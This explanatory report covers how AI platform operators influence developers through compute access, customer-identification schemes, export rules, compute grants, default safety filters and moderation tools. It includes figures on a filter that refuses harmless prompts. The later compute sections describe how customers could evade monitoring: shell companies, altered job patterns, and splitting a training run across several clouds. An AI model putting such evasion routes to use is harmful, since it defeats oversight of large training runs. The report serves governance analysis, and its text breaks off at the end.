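# How AI platform operators influence developers: computing power, tools, terms of service and gatekeeping

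## AI platforms and the ways they influence developers

Few companies that sell AI products build every part themselves. A typical chatbot runs on rented computers, gets its replies from a model that another company trained, and reaches its customers through an app store. The companies that provide the computers, the model and the app store are all platform operators, meaning companies that control something other developers need to build, run, distribute or charge for an AI system. A developer here is a person or organisation that builds on a platform it does not control. Operators influence developers partly through what they supply, such as cheap computing power or ready-made code, and partly through what they forbid.

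The network of suppliers and customers is called the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) define one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient as downstream. They gathered more than 13,000 news stories, press releases and company blog posts from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract the relationships. After filtering, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained. The map is densest around the 36 model makers where the search began, and it leaves out private deals, so it may well miss a very small developer's dependence on its suppliers.

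### Five layers under one chatbot

Wrenfield is a hypothetical firm that four people set up to sell a companion chatbot. The chatbot is a character with a name and a past that talks with subscribers in the evening and remembers what they told it last week. The kinds of supplier Wrenfield needs are real.

Wrenfield starts by renting computers from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which provides processing, storage for the conversations and an internet connection. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) judge such companies indispensable to nearly everyone further down the supply chain. A cloud company can also raise its prices, ration its scarcest chips or close the account. If it closes the account, the chatbot stops working and Wrenfield has to rebuild it elsewhere from whatever copies it kept.

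Next, Wrenfield needs a model, which it can reach over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. Each time a subscriber types a message, Wrenfield's server sends it to the model provider, the company that trained the model, along with the character's description and the recent conversation. The provider's computers send back a reply, and Wrenfield pays by the amount of text. The provider can end the arrangement by refusing the requests. It can also apply pressure gradually by raising the price, capping requests per minute, or retiring the version on which Wrenfield tuned its character. Hopkins and colleagues describe the resulting lock-in, in which an application that relies on one model's quirks is costly to move to another.

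Developers can instead download a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produced, and run the model on rented computers. The provider cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machine, but it can license the weights on terms that forbid certain uses and sue over a breach, or decline to release the next version.

Downloadable models usually come from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where users upload them. Wrenfield downloads its model there, along with an adapter, a small add-on file that changes what the model produces. It later uploads its own adapter so that hobbyists can try the character. The site gives Wrenfield storage, a search page and an audience. If the site removes the adapter's page, new users can no longer find the file there, but everyone who downloaded it still has it.

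To get on to phones, Wrenfield applies to Apple's App Store or Google Play. The store makes the app available to every owner of a compatible phone and handles installation and updates. Its reviewers can reject the app, ask for changes, or remove it after accepting it. If they reject or remove it, Wrenfield could still offer the chatbot on a web page, probably to fewer people. Finally, the payment company lets Wrenfield charge customers' cards every month. If it closes Wrenfield's account, the chatbot keeps running but the income stops. On a phone, the app store may also handle the payments.

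Operators' rules also reach developers and users through intermediaries. In one link that Cen and colleagues extracted, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits text to its model Claude, including customers of cloud companies and resellers and the end users of other firms' products. It would therefore cover Wrenfield's subscribers, who have no dealings with Anthropic. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages itself. Wrenfield knows its app but has little insight into the model. The model provider receives the text that Wrenfield sends but never sees the app around it, so it writes rules for a product that it mostly cannot inspect.

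### Boundary resources

In *Balancing platform control and external contribution in third-party development*, Ghazawneh and Henfridsson (2012) used the term "boundary resources" for the software tools and regulations through which a platform owner deals with outside developers at arm's length. These resources include APIs, software development kits (bundles of tools for writing programs for one platform), developer agreements and review guidelines. Later researchers have applied the term to AI.

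An operator designs boundary resources both to widen the range of things developers can make (resourcing) and to increase its own control over the platform and what people build on it (securing). The two often happen together. For example, Apple gave iPhone developers access to the phone's location, then announced that it would send back any app that used location mainly to target advertising. Developers who find the official tools too limited can also make their own, which Ghazawneh and Henfridsson call self-resourcing.

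The early iPhone is an example. When Apple launched the phone in June 2007, outside developers could only make applications that ran in its web browser, Safari. This suited Apple, which controlled the browser completely, and developers produced about 1,000 such applications. Other developers wanted their programs to run directly on the phone. On 10 October 2007, a group called the iPhone Dev Team released its first "jailbreak", a method of removing Apple's restrictions so that owners could install unofficial software. Less than a year later, more than 1.6 million devices had reportedly been jailbroken. Their owners used an unofficial installer, Cydia, which later added its own store.

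In response, Apple released a development kit in 2008, opened the App Store that July, and set up a team to review every app before customers could download it. By early 2009 there were 25,000 applications and 50,000 registered developers. Jailbreaking continued, but Ghazawneh and Henfridsson judge that it had become marginal compared with official app distribution.

This case supports only limited conclusions. "Marginal" is relative to an App Store that was growing very fast, so it doesn't indicate how many phones were jailbroken. The kit and the review process were introduced together, so the effect of better tools can't be separated from the effect of tighter rules. The researchers also chose the iPhone as an extreme case from which to build a theory. Other operators have settled the same tension differently. *The Evolution of Digital Platform Ecosystems*, which compares Apple's and Google's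 phone platforms from 2007 to 2024, describes two companies with similar stores and developer tools. Apple tied services and content tightly to its own devices, while Google left the devices to many manufacturers and kept control of services and data.

AI companies also supply developers with resources and exert control over them. In March 2026, OpenAI released ready-made safety instructions that developers can use to protect teenagers, including a set on romantic or violent roleplay, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). The instructions give Wrenfield free help with a problem it would otherwise have to solve alone, and they also let OpenAI shape how Wrenfield solves it.

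*Generative AI platforms as institutional catalysts of digital entrepreneurship* (Nzembayie and Urbano, 2025) is the fullest study of how such dependence affects firms. It covers OpenAI and the businesses around it from June 2020 to August 2025, using 100 of the company's releases and announcements, developers' and users' reactions on two online forums to 32 events, and public evidence about 24 dependent firms. Nzembayie and Urbano argue that firms depend on app stores for distribution but on model providers for capability. When a provider changes its model, the products built on it change too.

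Nzembayie and Urbano scored the mood on the forums, on a scale from −1 to +1, at +0.8 on average in 2020 and 2021 and at −0.3 during what they call the crisis of 2025. Worries about dependence came up in none of the events of 2020 and 2021, 60% of those of 2022 and 2023, and 75% of those of 2024. The low point in mood followed the release of GPT-5, when OpenAI withdrew older models that people had built their work around. After an outcry, the company brought them back, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "we totally screwed up".

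These percentages are weak evidence because the study covers only 32 events over five years, so each one rests on a handful of events. The researchers also chose forum discussions for their relevance to dependence, which makes worries about dependence more likely to appear. Forum posts record developers' mood, which may not match how well their firms are doing. The researchers acknowledge that public traces from one company's ecosystem are weak grounds for causal claims. The findings on how firms hedge are more concrete. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, added AI features to a product that works without them. Other firms use several providers where quality allows, or write an "abstraction layer", their own code that translates between their product and whichever model it uses. Like a jailbreak, though milder and permitted, an abstraction layer gives developers an interface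 they wanted and the operator didn't provide. Harvey, a legal AI company, instead built its core product around OpenAI's models, which gave it an edge over competitors but exposed it to every change of price or policy.

### Platform rules, laws and refusals

A platform rule is a condition of access that a private company sets. For example, OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid developers who use its models from letting minors use the service without the consent of a parent or guardian. A statute might impose a similar requirement, but a legislature would have passed it and a court could penalize violations. The usual penalty for breaking a platform rule is loss of access, and developers must appeal to the company that imposed it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) state that the company's rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

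The two sets of duties overlap only partly. Anthropic prohibits erotic chats, which adults in many countries may lawfully enjoy, and Wrenfield could comply fully with Anthropic's policy and still break a data protection law. A company can also revise its rules much faster than a parliament can change the law, or waive them for chosen customers. OpenAI lists 14 revisions between February 2021 and October 2026, and grants selected partners exceptions case by case.

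Platform rules are different from a model's refusals, though people also confuse the two. Training gives a model a tendency to decline certain requests, whether or not anyone at Wrenfield has read the policy. Many providers also add filters that block some outputs as the model produces them. Anthropic notes that a block does not in itself mean that a user has violated the policy. Some rules also require the developer to act. Anthropic requires every consumer chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, at the start of each session or in the product's interface, and Wrenfield has to add that notice itself because training the model does not.

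A model provider's internal safety rules bind its own staff, for instance by requiring certain tests before the company releases a new model. They affect Wrenfield only by changing what the provider offers and when.

### From a rule to its effects

Assessing what a platform rule achieves involves checking whether the operator enforces it, whether the developer's behaviour changes, and whether the system that reaches the public becomes safer, or at least different. A rule can pass one of these tests and still fail the next.

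Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, yet the American consumer group PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Some of the sellers may have been lying about the model, but if they were not, Google had not enforced its rule against them.

In November 2025, PIRG published tests in which Kumma, a teddy bear then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sexual topics and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. After these outside tests, OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended the bear's manufacturer, FoloToy, for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy also stopped selling the bear and began a safety review, according to the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions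 to Children* (2025).

It is unclear which model Kumma used after the suspension. AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that the toy now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI seemed to have restored the company's access. Futurism also suggested that the toy might use one of OpenAI's downloadable models, and complained that OpenAI would not clarify. By December the bear was on sale again, and when PIRG retested it, it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The suspension may be why the toy became safer on those topics, but bad publicity, a newer model or a better filter could also explain the change, and the reports provide no way to tell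 which did.

The Coze episode raises the possibility of displacement, which occurs when forbidden activity moves to another platform instead of stopping. Establishing displacement would require evidence that the forbidden conversations continued on the new model, not just that the supplier changed. PIRG's retest suggests that they did not continue for the topics it covered. Displacement is easy to imagine, though, for a companion chatbot like Wrenfield's. After a ban from one provider for sexual roleplay, the firm could download a model, run it on rented chips and continue without any provider's filter.

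A count of removals is a poor guide to safety, mainly because of displacement, in which removed products reappear on other platforms. Suppose an operator removes R products that each do harm h, and a share d of them reappears elsewhere, where each does harm k. Total harm then falls by R × (h − d × k). For example, if 60 of 100 removed chatbots return on another platform and behave as before, the removals cut the harm by 40%. If the new platform has no filters and each returning chatbot does twice the harm, the total rises by 20%. The operator would report 100 removals in both cases. The size of d depends on conditions such as whether developers can easily find another supplier.

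Removal counts can also understate a rule's effect because they leave out developers who never build a forbidden product because they expect to lose access. A rule that deters well may lead to few removals, and a rising count may only reflect more violations or a closer search by the operator. CNN quoted R. J. Cross, a co-author of PIRG's toy report, as calling the removal of one problematic product a good step but "far from a systemic fix"; many other AI toys were still on sale. To measure a rule's effect on safety, researchers would have to count such products across platforms before and after the rule took hold, then test those still in use, as PIRG did with a single toy bear.

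## Supplying, subsidising and refusing computing power

A company that controls computing power can sell it with conditions, give it away to encourage particular research, or refuse to supply it to a customer. Wrenfield, which rents a handful of chips to run its chatbot, will mostly deal with a price list and a standard contract. The conditions that researchers and governments have proposed concern much larger customers, which rent tens of thousands of chips to train new models.

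### Selling computing power on conditions

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to find out who their customers are, much as banks must. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim preferred supervising such rentals to banning them, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut off access, whereas a seller has no control over a chip once it has left the country.

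Under this proposal, a customer who wanted enough computing power to train one of the most capable models would first give the cloud company its name, proof of incorporation, tax number, and lists of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who really control the customer or own a large share of it). The cloud company would check these details against government registries and sanctions lists, ask in outline what the computing was for, and watch for use that didn't fit the answer. It would report customers who matched the government's definition of high-risk, for example because nobody could tell where their money came from.

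The scheme depends on noticing who is training a large model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, work out how a cloud company could do this with data it mostly has already. The basic measure is the number of calculations, or operations, that the customer's chips could have performed:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

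A cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long because it bills for them. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for one training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach it, at 34% utilisation (the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice). That looks a little high. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second for this kind of work, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. Few customers come close to either number. If Wrenfield trained its adapter on eight H100s, it would need more than a thousand years to reach the threshold.

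The calculation gives only an upper limit, since the customer may have run many small experiments, served a finished model to the public, or left the chips idle. To tell these apart, the cloud company can look at the machines' activity. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside internet. They suggest that a cloud company list the hardware it rents out that could train such a model, record the activity patterns that known jobs produce on it, and write rules or train a classifier to recognise them. It would then ask each large customer to declare what it was doing, compare the declaration with the machines' activity, and investigate any mismatch.

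| What the cloud company holds | What it can infer | How a customer could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | False documents or shell companies |
| Chips rented and hours billed | The most computing the customer could have done | Very hard within one account; easier across several suppliers |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Changing the job's pattern, probably at a cost in speed |
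| How hard each chip is working | A closer estimate of the computing done | The same |
| Code, training data and the model itself | Normally nothing, because it does not inspect them | |

Six interviews with large and small cloud companies support the claim that they often already collect the technical data, to keep their services running well. The evidence that they could classify jobs reliably is weaker. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told AI jobs apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but researchers had mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate produces many false alarms when reportable jobs are rare. If a cloud company ran 1,000 large jobs and five were reportable, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 50 false alarms.

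The last row of the table matters most for safety. A cloud company can't normally tell whether a customer trained on biological data or ran the safety tests it promised. Confidential computing, which uses sealed areas in newer chips, may one day let a customer prove one such fact without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully tested it for this purpose when Heim and colleagues wrote. For now, a cloud company can enforce conditions on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, but it must rely largely on the customer's word about what it makes.

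Even a perfect scheme of this sort would miss some dangerous systems. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing much computing power. They still chose a high threshold, because a low one would require cloud companies to do a great deal of paperwork on harmless customers.

### Customer identification in US law

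American law has adopted only parts of this. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the department as still processing the responses, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Both trackers may lag behind events, but VoveID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* reports that the rule was still not final in May 2026. VoveID sells identity checks and would gain from a final rule, so it had little reason to understate progress. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order,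 which was the basis for the duty to report AI training. The identity checks are based on an earlier order, from January 2021.

Cloud companies fought the proposal. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, they objected to the cost and argued that sophisticated criminals would fool them with fake identities. The second objection has some force against checking every small foreign account, but less against Egan and Heim's version, which covers a few very large customers whom a cloud company could afford to investigate properly. Microsoft had itself called for know-your-customer checks on such customers.

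The government has since acted through export controls instead. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein. A new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and narrows that exemption. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. A data centre that already served such companies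 has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is far below the tens of thousands of chips in Heim and colleagues' example, but the rule applies only to customers with particular national ties. It also excludes the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule does not require anyone to ask about an American developer's safety practices, even if the developer rents 50,000 chips.

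Congress has also considered a gentler measure. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This helps only if a company looks for misuse and is willing to lose the customer.

It is too early to know whether the November rule changes anything, and the history of banking gives reason to wait for evidence. American banks were legally required to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the requirement for more than a decade and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim draw on this history as a lesson for their own scheme. Some bank customers also responded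 to the penalty by hiding their transactions better.

### Giving computing power away

A compute grant is computer time, or credit to buy it, that a government, company or charity awards for a stated purpose. The giver publishes a call for proposals, reviewers choose among the proposals, and the winners get hours on a particular machine. The giver can steer research by choosing which topics to invite and which projects to support.

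The largest American example is the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started in January 2024. It combines time on government supercomputers with gifts from companies. The first call for proposals was for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Microsoft offered $20 million of credit on its Azure cloud, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credit on its models for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. The European Union's "AI factories" are built around public supercomputers and offer start-ups and small companies free computing time, training and technical help. The EU had chosen 19 by October 2025. On a smaller scale, the Center for AI Safety, an American charity, lets safety researchers use its cluster of chips for free.

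Donated cloud credit can also steer researchers towards the donor's products. Azure credit, for example, cannot be spent on Amazon's cloud. A laboratory that uses Azure credit for two years will learn Microsoft's tools and store its data in Microsoft's formats, and may well stay with Azure when it has to pay.

The size of a grant also limits what its winner can study. A grant of 10,000 hours on one H100 provides about 1.2 × 10^22 operations at the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, or roughly one eight-thousandth of 10^26. That is plenty for adapting an existing model or examining how it works, but far too little to train a rival to the largest models. Grants of this size therefore favour research on models that someone else has already trained, whatever topics the call lists.

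Little is known about whether recipients do anything they would not otherwise have done. If a safety programme gives computing time to 100 projects, but 70 of the teams would have done the same work on their university's machines, the programme changed the direction of 30. A list of funded projects doesn't show which teams are in which group. A fair test would compare what applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost published over the next few years. Choosing among equally good proposals by lottery would allow a better test. Neither the NAIRR pilot nor the AI factories seem to have published such a comparison.

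Research on the "compute divide", the gap between researchers with a lot of computing power and those with little, gives some indirect evidence. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They found that large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities took part more in the major AI conferences after 2012, when deep learning unexpectedly began to outperform older methods. Because deep learning needs so much computing power, they treat its sudden success as a natural experiment that might show whether this need caused the change. They also use automated text analysis to argue that access to computing power widened the gap between large companies and less prestigious universities.

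Ahmed and Wahed's design gives better evidence of causation than a simple comparison would, but it isolates the effect of deep learning, not of computing power alone. Deep learning also made large datasets and skilled engineers more valuable, and companies had more of both. The study also measures who publishes at AI conferences, not what individual researchers choose to study.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) looks more directly at research topics. It sorts notable models by the type of institution that made them and the computing power used, then tracks who made the most compute-intensive ones over time. Academic-only teams became rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt.

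The paper says only that the compute divide "has coincided with" this change, and the data support little more than that. A lack of computing power probably pushed academics out of training large models, since nobody can train one without it. But the paper also mentions that academic groups may lack engineers who know the hardware, which extra chips would not have solved. Researchers who wanted to build large models may also have left universities for companies and taken their topics with them. Any of these causes would produce much the same graph. Both studies are also dated, since they describe the field before public grants of computing power for AI had grown to their present size.

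### Refusing a customer

Cutting off an account is technically easy, because cloud companies control the hardware and the software that assigns it. They routinely suspend customers for unpaid bills. They can also take less drastic steps, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips. Heim and colleagues judge that cutting off one particular model would be much harder, because the cloud company can't see which model is running.

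In 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a powerful customer, an Israeli military unit. In August that year the *Guardian*, with the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Some Microsoft employees had protested for months against the company's work for the Israeli military. In May the company had said that a review found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza.

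After the August report, Microsoft opened a second review with an outside law firm. In September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The investigators used Microsoft's business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not open the customer's files. Microsoft then disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit. It kept its other contracts with the ministry, including its cybersecurity work.

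Microsoft had billed for the storage all along, but journalists with inside sources had to explain what it was for. Once Microsoft knew what to look for, its records were enough to support the claim. This fits Heim and colleagues' account of what a cloud company can see.

The refusal's effects on the customer are less certain. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, well before Microsoft acted. The newspaper's sources said that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped supplying the service, and the unit had some trouble and expense. Nothing in the public record indicates that the surveillance ended, and if it continued elsewhere, it was displaced rather than stopped.

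A customer who loses one cloud provider needs another that is willing and able to serve it. For companies that train large models, the ability to switch depends partly on their contracts. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier until January 2025, when it accepted a right to make the first offer on new capacity instead. By November of that year, OpenAI had agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. Anthropic has taken investment and computing power from both Amazon and Google. A model provider with several suppliers can more easily reject a condition it dislikes.

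Such contracts can still bind a model company without being exclusive. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made with OpenAI and Anthropic. They found terms that required the model companies to spend a large share of the money they received on their investor's cloud. The report is good evidence of the contracts' terms, but it doesn't show whether a cloud company ever used them to change what a model provider built.

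Close ties with AI developers also make a cloud company a less reliable watchdog. Heim and colleagues point out that partners who both profit from rapid progress have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, would be checking itself. They suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protections and perhaps limits on the closest partnerships.

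### One training run on several clouds

A developer that can buy from several clouds can split a single job among them. Suppose a company wants to use 40,000 H100s for 90 days, enough to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, without any cloud company noticing. It could train for 30 days on one cloud, save the unfinished model as a file, and continue on a second cloud and then a third. Each cloud company would count about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold, but would also see 40,000 chips working fast enough to cross it in about 85 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to track the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total.

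If the company instead used 4,000 chips on each of ten clouds at once, neither figure would look remarkable. The chips would then have to exchange results between rival companies' data centres, which would slow the training and leave a record, because cloud providers meter the data that goes in and out. Heim and colleagues assumed in 2024 that large training runs needed chips in one place. This was a little too strict, because Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, though it owned them and had connected them with its own fast network.

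Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-chosen threshold discourages developers from splitting a training run among suppliers. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold lies just above the largest existing models, a developer would need more than ten suppliers to stay below it at each one, and few companies can supply that much. This argument holds for a run ten times over the threshold, but a run only slightly over it could be split between two suppliers. More efficient training methods also let developers train more capable models below the threshold without splitting the work, so Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly.

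Cloud companies would have to share customer information to catch a developer who splits a run between them. They would first need identity checks good enough to show that, for example, three customers with different names have the same owner. They may also need legal protection, because US competition law can restrict what rivals tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on this, and Heim and colleagues suggest technical methods for sharing only the necessary information. Banks face a similar problem with customers who break a large deposit into several small ones to avoid scrutiny, which is itself a crime under US law.

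The November 2026 export rule deals with part of the problem by requiring operators to add up the computing power they provide across "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to work as a whole. A customer therefore can't avoid the limit by spreading its chips around one company's buildings. But on Morrison Foerster's reading of the threshold, a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators would seem to stay below the limit at both, even if each operator had thoroughly checked who owned the company.

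## Developer tools, defaults and documentation

A platform operator can influence developers by making one way of building easier than the others, even if it forbids nothing. It often does this through defaults, the settings that apply when a developer doesn't choose. A small company faces hundreds of technical choices and has time to think hard about only a few. Wrenfield's four employees will probably keep the file format, filter level and documentation template that their tools start with, unless one of these defaults causes trouble.

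Software frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code, influence developers by making some designs easier to build than others. In PyTorch, a popular framework for AI, a conventional neural network takes a few lines of code, while an unusual design may need weeks of custom code and still run slowly. Shared protocols for connecting agents to other software have a similar effect.

Platform operators can help a safer option spread by making it convenient, as they have with file formats for saving models. PyTorch's usual method of saving can store program instructions along with the model's numbers, so a malicious file can take over the computer of whoever opens it. In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only the numbers and a short index. Hugging Face also built a tool that converts an existing model and proposes the change to its owner, who can accept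 or ignore it.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 model pages that were older than the format and were last changed in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from accepting the tool's proposal. Almost none of the owners deleted the old, unsafe file. The sample probably overstates adoption, because accepting a proposal in 2024 counted as a change and so could bring a page into the study.

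Owners accepted only 13.9% of the 43,596 proposals and left 83.5% open. Because anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, many proposals must have reached owners who had never asked for one or had lost interest in the model. Other owners worried, sometimes rightly, that the converted file would not work. One developer commented that the point of the format was faster loading rather than security. The tool made the safer format easy to adopt, but unlike a default, it still required owners to act.

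### Preset safety filters

Many providers run filters alongside their models, and these can check the user's message as well as the reply. Google's *Safety settings* guide for Gemini developers lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. For each one, the developer chooses how likely a message must be to contain the forbidden material before the filter blocks it. Blocking depends on probability rather than severity, so a filter may block "The robot punched me" and let through the more severe "The robot slashed me up".

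With Gemini 1.5, Google by default blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, but for Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Google justifies this by citing the models' own safety. If Wrenfield had built on Gemini 1.5 without touching the settings and later switched to one of these newer models, it would have lost the filters without deciding to. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* also mentions protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, which developers cannot turn off.

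Microsoft has kept its default content filters and added more. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, its cloud service blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium or high severity by default. Any customer can make these filters stricter or looser, but needs Microsoft's approval to switch them off. Filters for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) and for copyrighted material are now also on by default, though they were off by default in an earlier version of the guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*.

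These changes would make good natural experiments. Google could compare, before and after its change, how many applications ran with filters and how often harmful replies reached users. Neither company seems to have published such a comparison.

### A moderation service, step by step

A moderation service judges content and leaves the decision about it to the developer. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free one. Suppose that a subscriber sends Wrenfield's chatbot a still from a war film. Wrenfield's server forwards the picture to OpenAI in a request with two parts, the name of the moderation model and the content to check. OpenAI's guide gives an example of the reply for such a picture, and its main fields are these:

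| Field in the reply | Value for the war film still | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True | The model judges the content potentially harmful |
| Category: violence | True, score 0.86 | High confidence that the picture shows violence |
| Category: graphic violence | False, score 0.38 | Not confident enough to flag it as graphic |
| Category: sexual | False, score near 0 | No sign of sexual content |

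The full reply covers 13 categories. Wrenfield can also request these scores with an ordinary chatbot reply, and OpenAI then checks both the subscriber's message and the chatbot's answer.

If Wrenfield ignores the flag, the service does nothing further. The chatbot model "still generates normally", in the guide's words, and Wrenfield's app shows the subscriber whatever the model produces. To block a reply, Wrenfield has to write code that responds to the flag, such as by hiding the text or showing a helpline number. OpenAI's usage policy still applies, so a developer who ignores the scores can break the rules on what its product may do.

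Even a careful developer can misuse OpenAI's moderation service. Many chatbots display a reply word by word as the model writes it, but the moderation scores arrive only when the reply is complete, after the user has read most of it. The service may also flag a polite refusal to discuss suicide because it mentions suicide. OpenAI plans to keep updating the moderation model, so a cut-off score that works well this year may need adjusting next year.

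### Open classifiers and test kits

A developer who runs a downloaded model gets no filter from a provider's servers, but can download one. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are all safety classifiers, models that sort text into safe and unsafe. *AprielGuard* (2025) points out that hosted moderation tools tend to have fixed policies that are hard to adapt, so a downloaded classifier can also suit developers whose needs differ from a hosted service's categories. Many classifiers are available, but *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, reports that developers often struggle to find one with the behaviour and speed they need.

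Filters also frustrate legitimate users by blocking harmless requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter called Jev, placed in front of a small language model, on 970 prompts. The filter cut the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. A less strict set-up, which let uncertain prompts through and checked some of the answers, allowed 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of harmless ones.

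The trade-off depends on how many users mean harm. If Wrenfield received 10,000 messages and 100 were harmful, the strict filter would cut harmful answers from about 73 to 2 and raise wrongful refusals from about 120 to 1,070. The real number of wrongful refusals would probably be lower, because the harmless test prompts were designed to resemble dangerous requests. Still, a firm that sells friendly conversation has an obvious reason to loosen such a filter.

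Filters also vary widely in quality. *Monet* (2026) tested five safety mechanisms on image models that people had tailored for harmful services. One mechanism, Safety Checker, detected only about one in six unsafe attempts.

Evaluation kits, such as the UK AI Security Institute's free Inspect, supply code for running safety tests and often the tests themselves. They make it easy to test for harms that already have tests, but a hurried developer may well skip the others. There seems to be no good evidence on whether these kits lead developers to test more or only to test differently.

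### Whether developers keep the safeguards

Researchers have measured how app developers respond to warnings, but no published study seems to measure how many developers keep, loosen or switch off the preset filters on Google's or Microsoft's models. The companies could count this from their own records. The nearest evidence is about a coding tool and downloadable models.

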